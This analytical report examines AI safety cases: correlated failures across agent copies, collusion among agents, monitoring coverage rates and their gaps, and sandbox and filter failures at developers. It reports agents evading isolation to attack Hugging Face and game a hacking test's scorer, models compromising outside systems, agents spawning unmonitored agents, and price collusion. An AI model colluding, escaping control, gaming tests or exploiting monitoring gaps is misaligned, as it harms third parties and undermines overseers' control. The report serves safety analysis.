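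Both cases average 0.01 failed copies per day, but the damage can differ. For example, a single failure might cost $10,000 because staff notice it and repair the work, while 1,000 simultaneous failures might overwhelm the staff and cost $1 billion.

| Pattern | Daily chance of a single failure | Daily chance that all copies fail | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1% | Practically zero | $100 |
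| One-tenth of each copy's risk is shared | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,090 |
| All of the risk is shared | Zero | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 |

With these figures, shared failures account for most of the expected loss once they exceed about 1% of each copy's risk. Few developers could show that the share is smaller. A safety case should therefore plan for simultaneous failure when it sets limits on severe harm. The company has to be able to stop every copy at once and keep operating without them. The pattern of independent failures is still useful for planning ordinary daily staffing.

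Whether failures are independent or shared also affects how much evidence a clean record provides. After a year without a failure, the company could cite 365,000 agent-days of safe operation. If failures were independent and the 1 in 100,000 estimate were right, a clean year would have only a 2.6% chance of happening, so the true rate is probably lower. If the fault is shared, the company has in effect observed only 365 days, however many copies it ran. A clean year would then have a 99.6% chance of happening even if the estimate were right, so it is almost no evidence of a lower rate.

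Shared failures are at least easier to notice. Suppose a monitor reads one-tenth of the agents' work and recognises half of the failures it reads. It has a 5% chance of catching a single failed copy, but if 100 copies fail, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one. This works only if the monitor does not share the fault. Anderson therefore argues that monitors should always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different model family.

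### What Anthropic's reports say about collusion

Anthropic uses Claude models to grade and monitor other Claude models, so a fault the models share, or deliberate cooperation between them, could weaken the evidence in its safety arguments. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *Risk Report* for February 2026 both contain a section headed "Limited opportunity for collusion". There, Anthropic considers whether the grading models might systematically help Opus 4.6 hide evidence that it was pursuing dangerous goals, and finds this unlikely. Anthropic describes the first report as nearly identical to the corresponding part of the second, so both sections make essentially the same argument.

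The argument has three pieces of evidence:

1. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in key settings. They chose a substantial minority of these without relying on the models' scores, for instance at random. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. For one sabotage test, however, they read only a small handful of transcripts.
2. Anthropic set up small trials in which a misaligned monitor might be tempted to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Nothing concerning happened, but the grading was largely automatic and the grader was Opus 4.5, a close relative.
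3. Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference for its own work when grading it. The test told the model that the work was its own, which does not happen in real use.

The human reading is the best of the three because it does not depend on Claude and could also reveal innocent mistakes by the graders. It supports the modest conclusion that graders were not covering up on a large scale in the settings people checked. The other two are weaker, as Anthropic's own caveats suggest.

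Despite its heading, the section does not cover agents that work together in a team, which Anthropic discusses elsewhere in the reports. Anthropic expects, without direct evidence, that Opus 4.6 does not generally use coded text, and thinks copies are unlikely to be able to pass each other complex plans this way. Copies can also communicate in plain text, but automatic monitors or employees watch those channels. If a large piece of worrying information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one human operator would probably see it. Most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so Anthropic thinks people could probably stop the spread in time.

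This reasoning fits a company in which many employees each work with a few agents much better than it fits a large team of agents. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic describes a run in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. No researcher directed them. Every agent ran the same early version of Fable 5.2 in its own sandbox, an isolated machine without internet access. A classifier checked each command and file edit before it took effect, and an offline monitor reviewed every action. The agents divided the tasks and exchanged notes through a shared database.

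These controls are stricter than most of those in the February report, but they leave little for people to do. If all the agents worked throughout, they put in 28,700 agent-hours, or more than three years of round-the-clock work. Tens of hours of human reading would cover a tiny part of this, and the run was over before "a few days" had passed. Almost the whole argument therefore depends on the automatic monitors, and the case for the deployment, as well as for the tests, relies on the claim that AI monitors do not cover for AI agents. A computer independently verifies every step of the proof, but most of the work that companies give to agents has no equivalent check.

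Agents that share a channel can spread attitudes through it as well as tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's August risk report, describes a team of agents assigned to find training data that was likely to cause misalignment but unlikely to alarm human reviewers. One agent wrote in the team's shared notepad that it was uncomfortable about evading safety monitoring, and the others then refused the task too. A bad idea could spread in the same way, and Anthropic called the episode worrying, though many people would approve of the refusal. A human supervisor did find out, as Anthropic's argument predicts, but only after three days, and the supervisor noticed the team's slow progress rather than the message.

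A much more serious case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer of a hacking test. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to learn something for the group, and together the agents got further than any of them could have alone.

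Anderson points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests and used models with fewer refusals on cyber tasks, so the incident does not show that Anthropic's monitored channels would fail. Still, it shows that agents may act together without instructions, so a safety case should not treat them as isolated just because somebody intended them to be.

Agents can coordinate without sending messages. In a pricing game, Anthropic gave three to eight agents the same costs and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public price list, and a monitor that reads messages would not detect that coordination. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*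 (2026) also reports that behaviour resembling collusion arises fairly often under realistic conditions without instruction, and that safeguards on individual agents are not enough to prevent it.

Anderson concludes that a safety case will fail if it relies on evidence that models have no consistent hidden goals. A group of models can misbehave without such goals if something in their shared surroundings triggers the same bad behaviour in every member. Anthropic partly concedes the point in its February report, where it calls its case against misalignment that appears only in certain situations "somewhat weaker". The danger may still be small today. Anderson finds Anthropic's August assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, and cites a study in which Papadopoulos et al. found the spread of misaligned ideas between agents easy to contain for now. But Anderson suspects that this spread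 is hard to simulate realistically, and expects many of Anthropic's arguments to weaken as developers train more agents to work in teams.

### Safety cases for groups of agents

One response is to write the safety case for the group as a whole. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* summarises, provides some of the groundwork. It distinguishes three ways a group can fail and names seven risk factors, including network effects and selection pressures. The experiments above include an example of each failure, and each example suggests something a group's safety case should contain.

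| Failure | Example | What the case should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination: agents share a goal but fail to cooperate | Groups of four choose the wrong option although they hold all the facts | Test results for the whole group |
| Conflict: agents have different goals and fail to cooperate | Three copies with contradictory orders sabotage each other | A rule for settling contradictory orders |
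| Collusion: agents cooperate where they should not | Sellers match prices without exchanging messages | Monitoring of results as well as messages |

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) argues that human-level general ability could first appear in a network of more limited agents with complementary skills, and that safety research has concentrated too much on single models. It proposes that agents interact inside controlled virtual markets with audit records, reputations, human oversight and rules for transactions.

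Developers are far from carrying out either proposal. Anderson found hardly any tests of groups of AI systems in the system cards that developers publish with their models, apart from a simulated business competition and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

One objection is that no single developer can make a safety case for a whole ecosystem. Anthropic cannot inspect OpenAI's unreleased models, read the traffic between other companies' agents, or stop an open model that somebody runs at home. A developer held responsible for all of this would either never finish its safety case or fill it with guesses.

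The objection is right about the open internet, but much of the immediate risk comes from groups that one organisation controls. The Australian Government's *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) gives agents under "singular governance" a chapter of their own. Anthropic's team of 1,000 is such a group, and so were OpenAI's 1,200 agents. The organisation chooses the model, the number of copies and the channels, and it can keep complete logs. It could make a claim like this one:

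> Up to 1,000 copies of this model version, working for at most 30 hours without internet access and sharing one database, have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per run of causing severe harm. This includes the chance that all copies fail together.

Each limit in the claim addresses a problem described above. If the organisation adds a second model, the two models may be able to do something together that neither can do alone. A new channel would give faults another way to spread. Either change would require new tests of the group.

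When agents with different owners interact on a shared site, such as a marketplace or a code-sharing site, the site's operator is better placed than any developer to make the safety case. The operator sees the traffic and can limit how fast agents act or block them, but it knows little about how they work. Developers could supply that information by publishing the conditions under which their own safety claims hold, as Barrett and colleagues recommend.

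Nobody controls which other AI agents a model interacts with on the open internet. A developer can state what it assumes about those agents, test its model with the ones it can obtain, and say how much harm would follow if its assumptions were wrong. The tests will go out of date whenever another company releases a model.

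## Staff, monitoring and test environments inside the developer

Safety cases rely heavily on assumptions about the developer's own staff and systems. They assume that people review the model's work, that people or monitors read the logs, that the filters are on and that test environments have no connection to the outside world. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that several of these assumptions had been false, one for eleven months. Such assumptions should be the easiest to get right, because a developer has far more control over its own organisation than over other companies' agents.

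### How Anthropic uses its own model

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, has a short section on usage patterns that is a good example of a developer documenting a model's operating context. Anthropic says its staff use the model widely for research, training, security and safeguards, both with and without frequent human interaction. The model often works as an autonomous agent and can use computing resources, but it has no permission to manage access controls. A small set of outside customers can also use it, but the report does not cover harm through outside use because the model is not on general release.

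Anthropic concludes from these facts that the model has the opportunity to do most of the harmful things the report considers, so the company cannot rule any of them out just by pointing to the model's limited access.

The same document explains how the risk depends on human review. If models could not reliably do complex technical work and people heavily reviewed everything the models did, Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely. If models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, the likelihood would be higher and would depend on how prone the models are to misbehave and how well the company monitors them.

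Because the assumptions about usage are written down, readers can check them against events. In the same month, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the key gave them access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights or customer data. The breach was small, but Anthropic had left outside use out of the report because of its list of outside users, and for those two weeks that list was incomplete.

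In the section on usage, Anthropic describes one situation with heavy review and another with very little, but gives no figure for how far it has moved from the first towards the second. The share of code changes that staff merge without a person reading them would be a reasonable measure. Anthropic admits to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considered them tolerable for this model but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

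### Eight pathways and eight claims

Anthropic's next risk report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covers the period up to 15 July. Its argument about misalignment concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased, slightly more capable model called Model 2. The danger in question is that a model with a lot of access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Honest mistakes by the model do not count. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

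1. The model holds back effort across safety research in general.
2. It sabotages particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants weaknesses in code that would help future misaligned models.
4. It corrupts the training data of future models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates independently.
6. It keeps running inside the company without authorisation.
7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
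8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

The total risk then has three parts: misalignment that arises by accident and acts through these pathways, accidental misalignment that acts through any other pathway, and misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. Anthropic divides the first part again, into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that is "pervasive" (it would show up across a broad range of inputs) and unknown misalignment that is "context-dependent" (it appears only in conditions that tests may miss). For each of these types,

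risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

Six of the eight claims bear directly on these factors or on combinations of them, or support the others. The ratings are as follows.

| Type of misalignment | Chance | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
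| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, together with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7, that the list of pathways is sufficient, covers the second part of the total. Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low, partly because few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe and partly because anyone who did would have to evade Anthropic's monitoring.

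Claim 1 is not in the table, but it supports much of what is there. The claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe misalignment, but that is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have shown detectable signs. Claim 1 also supports the last column, because Anthropic can stop only what it detects.

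Suppose, as an invented example, that a type of misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring and would cause 100 units of harm, of which safeguards would fail to prevent 10%. The risk is 0.01 × 100 × 0.10 = 0.1 units. If the model turns out to be good at hiding misalignment, its clean record is weaker evidence, so the chance might rise to 5%, and the safeguards might miss 80% of the harm. The risk is then 0.05 × 100 × 0.80 = 4 units, which is 40 times as much, because one false premise affected both the chance of misalignment and the share of harm that safeguards miss.

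Anthropic concedes in the report that it may be wrong about covert capabilities, in which case many of its other claims would fail. It also warns that capabilities and inclinations could change suddenly as models grow. It is inherently hard to detect when a model is holding back effort. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic became less confident that subtle misalignment will not arise by accident. The analysis covers only present models and what they might do to their successors.

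Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company thinks its arguments probably still support "very low", but it raised the rating because it had become less certain. In the review *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi welcomes the report's candour but would lean towards "medium". The review also calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition but useful only if somebody can measure its terms. Nobody has published a definition of where "very low" ends and "low" begins, so neither rating can be shown to be wrong.

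### Whether eight pathways are enough

The formula in the August report can be right about all eight pathways and still miss a catastrophe that happens through a ninth, which Claim 7 has to rule out. Anthropic's argument for Claim 7 is essentially that it thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, that the eight pathways cover what it could think of, and that for each one it has a strong case that the harm is unlikely or that staff would catch it in time. According to thezvi, Anthropic also relies on Claim 7 when it argues in Claim 5 that it would stop irreversible harm, so a gap in the list would weaken both claims.

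The number of pathways has changed between reports. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which took six months, involved hundreds of people and listed nine pathways. The April update for Mythos Preview listed six, and the August report lists eight. The two pathways missing from the April update but present in August take place at other AI developers and in governments, and Anthropic had excluded outside use in April because the model was not on general release. The right list therefore depends on who uses the model and for what, and Claim 7 has to be argued again whenever that changes.

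In a review, thezvi objects that preparing for eight dangers is little evidence about dangers nobody listed. The eight would be good evidence only if they resembled a held-out test, a set of problems that Anthropic had not specifically prepared for. thezvi also criticises the focus on deliberate harm, pointing to OpenAI's incident in July, where much of the damage was a side effect of models pursuing something else. Anthropic's definition in April included harm that a misaligned action causes as a side effect, so this criticism applies more to the choice of pathways than to the definition.

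The incidents of 2026 provide a small held-out test of the list of pathways. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on a hacking test. Pathway 7 comes closest to describing this, but the agents were not trying to undermine anyone's research. During Anthropic's own tests, models attacked the systems of outside organisations that had nothing to do with AI safety research or government, and no pathway describes this well. These incidents don't refute Claim 7, because it concerns only catastrophes and none of them was one. But the list would not have led anyone to look for the kind of misbehaviour that occurred, which is a reason to doubt that it would do better with a larger event.

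A developer could check such a list more systematically with a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. They mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. As an invented example, suppose an outside group that has not seen Anthropic's eight pathways writes down ten of its own, and five are the same. The estimated total is 8 × 10 ÷ 5 = 16. The two lists contain 13 different pathways between them, so about three would still be missing. The method assumes that every pathway is equally easy to think of, but both lists will miss the ones that are hard to imagine, so 16 would be an underestimate. If the overlap were only two, the estimate would be 40, which would cast serious doubt on Claim 7.

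### How much the monitors read

Claim 5 rests partly on a four-step argument. A model that tried to cause catastrophic harm would probably have to try many times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then stop the rest. The second step depends on monitoring coverage, and thezvi quotes Anthropic's figures for it.

One monitor, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, reads what the model writes. It covers all traffic with extended reasoning from the most common agent scaffolds for most internal users, and 5% of certain other traffic in which the model appears to use tools. A second monitor, which runs on Opus 4.8, also reads the prompts. It samples 25% of the exchanges on common coding scaffolds in which the model might do something with a real effect, and 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. A further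 stage removes likely false alarms, and staff then read about 50 cases a week.

The table applies these rates to a model that makes 20 harmful attempts. It assumes, for illustration, that a monitor recognises half of the attempts it reads.

| Share of traffic read | Chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Over 99.9% |
| 25% | 93% |
| 25%, if the next stage discards half of the true alarms | 72% |
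| 5% | 40% |
| 0.2% | 2% |
| None | 0% |

Coverage therefore matters much more than whether the monitor recognises 50% or 60% of what it reads. The third row is realistic, because in two of Anthropic's tests the stage that removes false alarms also removed most of the true ones. That stage is still needed, because it cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, and without that reduction 50 cases a week would be unworkable.

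The calculation assumes that the monitor's chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. But if a model repeats an attempt that the monitor missed, the monitor may miss it every time. A model might also choose to act where coverage is missing. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of these gaps, although when Anthropic asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they did not name the ones it knew of. Some harm also needs only one attempt, and at 25% coverage the chance of catching that attempt is one in eight.

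Anthropic reports a case in which such gaps occurred. An employee whose AI use was unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other unmonitored agents on machines with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. If the agents had broken nothing, they might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Monitors also depend on what the model writes down. Anthropic found that, in several training runs, the process that calculates rewards had received the model's written reasoning. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. The problem affected an estimated 5.1% of the episodes used to train Mythos Preview and 2.7% of those for Mythos 5. Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

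### Sealed tests and filters that were off

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face also challenged the assumption that hacking tests are sealed off. According to OpenAI's (2026) technical report, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend and involved tens of thousands of automated actions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion the week before OpenAI did, without knowing which model was behind it.

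OpenAI had reduced refusals and switched off monitoring for the test. There are good reasons to test a model without refusals, but removing each safeguard makes safety depend more on those that remain. Suppose isolation, refusals and monitoring each fail 1% of the time, independently. All three would fail together one time in a million. With refusals and monitoring off, the chance of failure is one in a hundred. A developer whose safety case counts on several layers of protection has to state whether all of them are present during testing.

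After the incident, OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's technical report also lists better alerts, monitoring of models' written reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents.

Anthropic had made a similar assumption and did not know it was false. Anthropic says it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and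 on 30 July reported three incidents in which models had compromised the systems of three organisations.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April (Willison, 2026), so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. A much wider search later found a fourth. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in tests built by the same partner, and 0dev's *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems* dates the fourth to January. By the time of the wider search, members of the US Congress had questioned the first one in a letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), asking which period and tests the 141,006 runs covered and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were only three incidents.

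Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. (The review by thezvi describes all 141,006 as runs with internet access, but this is the number that Anthropic searched.) A person reading 50 random runs a week would take about nine years, on average, to come across one. Staff could realistically have noticed only if something had alerted them, and nobody expected to need the obvious alert, one for connections to outside addresses.

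According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic now requires testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, keep cyber tests offline by default and monitor the models continuously. It also gave METR, which evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation. When Anthropic reviewed its internal tests, it found that models had exploited several misconfigured sandboxes but had not compromised any outside system.

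Better isolation would not have prevented every incident. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately connected it (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic had not yet studied the transcripts when it published its risk report ten days later, so the report's rating did not take them into account.

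The third failure involved the filters that stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual reviewers received nothing to review. The Next Web, which reports these details, does not say how Anthropic discovered the gap.

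This assumption had never been stated. Anthropic writes that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Outside firms vetted the contractors, and many of those firms had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. In AISI's example of a safeguard argument, attackers spend time getting past the safeguards, but here they could have applied to work as contractors instead.

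Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, and 62 from neither. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate attempts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, provided that Sonnet 5 missed little. It is less reassuring about the organisation, because Anthropic raised its February rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" and concluded that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely to exist.

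A fourth error fits the same pattern. Anthropic meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data, but misconfigured filters let the transcripts through for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

### Whether staff would still notice

The claim that "staff would notice" used to assume that engineers wrote the code, colleagues read it, and someone would spot anything odd. Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its products. Opus 4.8 helps review the changes, and thezvi infers that people no longer do most of the review.

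Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's engineers can properly review 1,000 changes a week and spot 60% of the harmful ones. With AI, the number of changes rises to 8,000 a week. If the engineers review as carefully as before, they can read only one change in eight, and they catch 7.5% of the harmful ones. The company therefore adds an AI reviewer that catches 90%. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the engineers and of the AI that wrote the code, the company now catches 91%. But if half of the harmful changes are of a kind that neither the AI author nor the AI reviewer can recognise, the figure falls to 49%, which is lower than the original 60% even though every change is now reviewed.

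A safety case therefore cannot treat AI review as either equivalent to human review or worthless. The developer has to measure how often the AI reviewers' errors coincide with those of the AI that writes the code. It could do this by planting harmful changes and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Barrett and colleagues propose for their fictional robot maker. Some of the planted changes would have to come from the same model that writes the company's ordinary code.

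AI also notices things that staff could not, since no team of people could have read 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft of the August risk report, with access to internal documents, messages and code. In 24 minutes it produced three criticisms, which the company called fair and published. One was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Another was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident unusually informative about alignment. Mythos 5 pointed out that it was itself one of the models whose safety the report assesses. Its criticisms are useful because people can check them, but if it had found no problems, that would have been weak evidence that the draft was sound.

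Developers also use their staff to assess what a model can do. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate research were no longer informative by February, so its risk report that month relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic concluded from the survey and some other evidence that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

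METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds the survey of 16 employees too weak to show that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. The crucial question was whether it could do so within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it even if they put the chance at 40%. METR suggests adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any number.

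Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misread the question or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never gave a direct answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but notes that following up only on the worrying answers can bias the results. The survey's title and wording also made clear which result would let the company rule out the danger. METR's own productivity experiments have also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

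METR also objects to the argument itself. Anthropic ruled out full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research. Every employee could then truthfully answer that the model cannot replace them.

METR nevertheless agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It bases this on its own tests and on months of public use that produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Outsiders cannot use an internal model such as Model 2, so there is no comparable evidence from public use. When a developer keeps its best models internal, its safety case depends more on what its own staff notice.

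The review is limited because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it neither did so nor asked for redactions. The updated version also takes account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends the original version, which assesses the report as METR received it.

### Safety cases for training

Most of these failures happened before or outside a public release. A safety case that begins at release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models involved was not yet public and the harm happened during a test. In September 2026 OpenAI issued guidelines on safety cases for training, which move the argument earlier.

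A safety case for a training run lacks some of the evidence available to a case for release. The model does not yet exist in its final form, so the developer has to rely on tests of earlier versions, and nobody outside the company has used it. The argument therefore has to rest on the conditions under which staff train and test the model, and the developer has to include its assumptions about isolation, monitoring and access to other systems in the case. Writing them down would have given somebody a reason to check a faulty test environment, though it would not have repaired it.

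The table rewrites the assumptions from this year's failures as claims that a reviewer can test.

| Background assumption | A version that somebody can check |
|---|---|
| Test environments are sealed off | Before each run, someone outside the test team confirms that no connection to the internet works |
| Filters cover the model's users | Every day, staff send a harmless marked request through each route to the model and confirm that the filters stop it |
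| Monitors would catch sabotage | Testers plant harmful actions on each route and publish the share that the monitors catch |
| People review important work | The developer reports what share of merged code a person has read |
| Safeguards back each other up | The case names the safeguards that are off during each kind of test |

A daily test request on the contractor platforms would have revealed the missing filters within a day, but only if someone had listed those platforms as routes to test, and in February Anthropic had not thought of them as a risk. One way to detect unlisted routes is to count every request answered by the computers that run a model and every request checked by the filters. If the first count is millions higher than the second, some requests are arriving by a route that nobody listed.

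## Institutions, rival developers and public defences

A developer can check its own filters and test environments at any time, but its safety case also depends on things it cannot check, such as whether a hospital has spare beds, whether the police will investigate a fraud and how quickly a water company installs software updates. These determine how much harm follows when a safeguard fails. The safety case also depends on what rival developers release. The largest developers address both in their safety frameworks, and assume that other organisations will carry on roughly as they do now, or do better.

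### Where the frameworks count on society

The clearest example is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. For each dangerous capability, Google recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights from theft, using a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. For a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, it recommends level 2 with some additions. Google thinks higher levels are probably not worth the harm to innovation, because of the potential for automated cyber-defence and "social adaptation as a response to exfiltration".

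This assumption is stated but untested. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so defenders would have to adapt before the thieves did much damage. Many victims of the recent attacks described by the NCSC had not adopted even existing defences, and automated defences would not protect organisations that had not installed them.

Google recommends the same security level for models that help with biological and chemical weapons, but for a different reason. It expects the people who would gain most from such a model to lack the resources to steal it. It concedes that a theft could be highly damaging, because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. Google's reasoning fails if a skilled group steals the weights and then publishes or sells them.

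Google also warns that the theft of a model that substantially speeds up AI development could harm society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it. A single model may be good at both hacking and AI research, so stealing it could weaken the adaptation that Google relies on to justify lighter security for hacking capabilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on society when choosing which dangers to track. To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". Harm that builds up slowly and can be repaired does not qualify, and excluding it makes sense only if somebody will repair it. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, partly because it thinks many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", though it still forbids political manipulation in its usage rules and investigates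 influence operations. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework, which dates from April 2025, was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on governments. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic would strengthen its safeguards, draft recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. These recommendations protect people only if a government funds the detectors and hospitals have a plan for the patients. Anthropic also left cyberattacks out of the core threats in its August risk report. thezvi finds this odd but understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. The damage they do depends on how fast power companies, banks and hospitals recover.

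### What happens when a rival releases a dangerous model

All three developers measure some dangerous capabilities against a baseline that doesn't change when rivals release new models. OpenAI compares the help its model gives a novice in making known biological or chemical weapons with the help available from the tools of 2021. For misuse, Google uses a baseline without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A rival's release therefore cannot make a model look harmless in these tests, which avoids one of the problems with marginal risk described earlier. But rivals' releases can still affect what the developers do once a model has crossed the threshold.

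OpenAI has the most explicit rule. If another developer releases a system with a comparably dangerous capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share evidence that they are stronger.

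These conditions apply when OpenAI adjusts the level of safeguards it requires. Separately, when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, among other factors. OpenAI does not require itself to announce how much this baseline risk counted in a particular decision.

Google lists rival models among the factors that determine whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other developers give similar models. Google leaves rivals out of its list of factors for deploying models that speed up AI research, but the rule on matching security also applies to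 those models.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Previously it had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. It now separates what it plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot promise to do alone. It does promise to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both of which concern what it calls "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research:

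- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument. It must then at least match their overall reduction of risk.

Suppose four companies have such models and one is careless. Anthropic has no lead and not all its competitors are safe, so neither promise applies. Anthropic had this situation in mind when it rewrote the policy. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but leaves that to its own judgement.

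| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals can affect | The safeguards it requires | Whether it accepts the remaining misuse risk, and how well it protects weights | Whether it goes ahead when industry-wide risk is high |
| Lower limit tied to rivals | Must stay more protective than the rival | Security may match that of similar models | Must match rivals only if all of them are demonstrably safe |
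| Disclosure attached to the rule | Public announcement and supporting information | None | Analysis in a risk report |
| Little is known about rivals | Full safeguards stay in place | Case-by-case judgement | The promises to delay may not apply |

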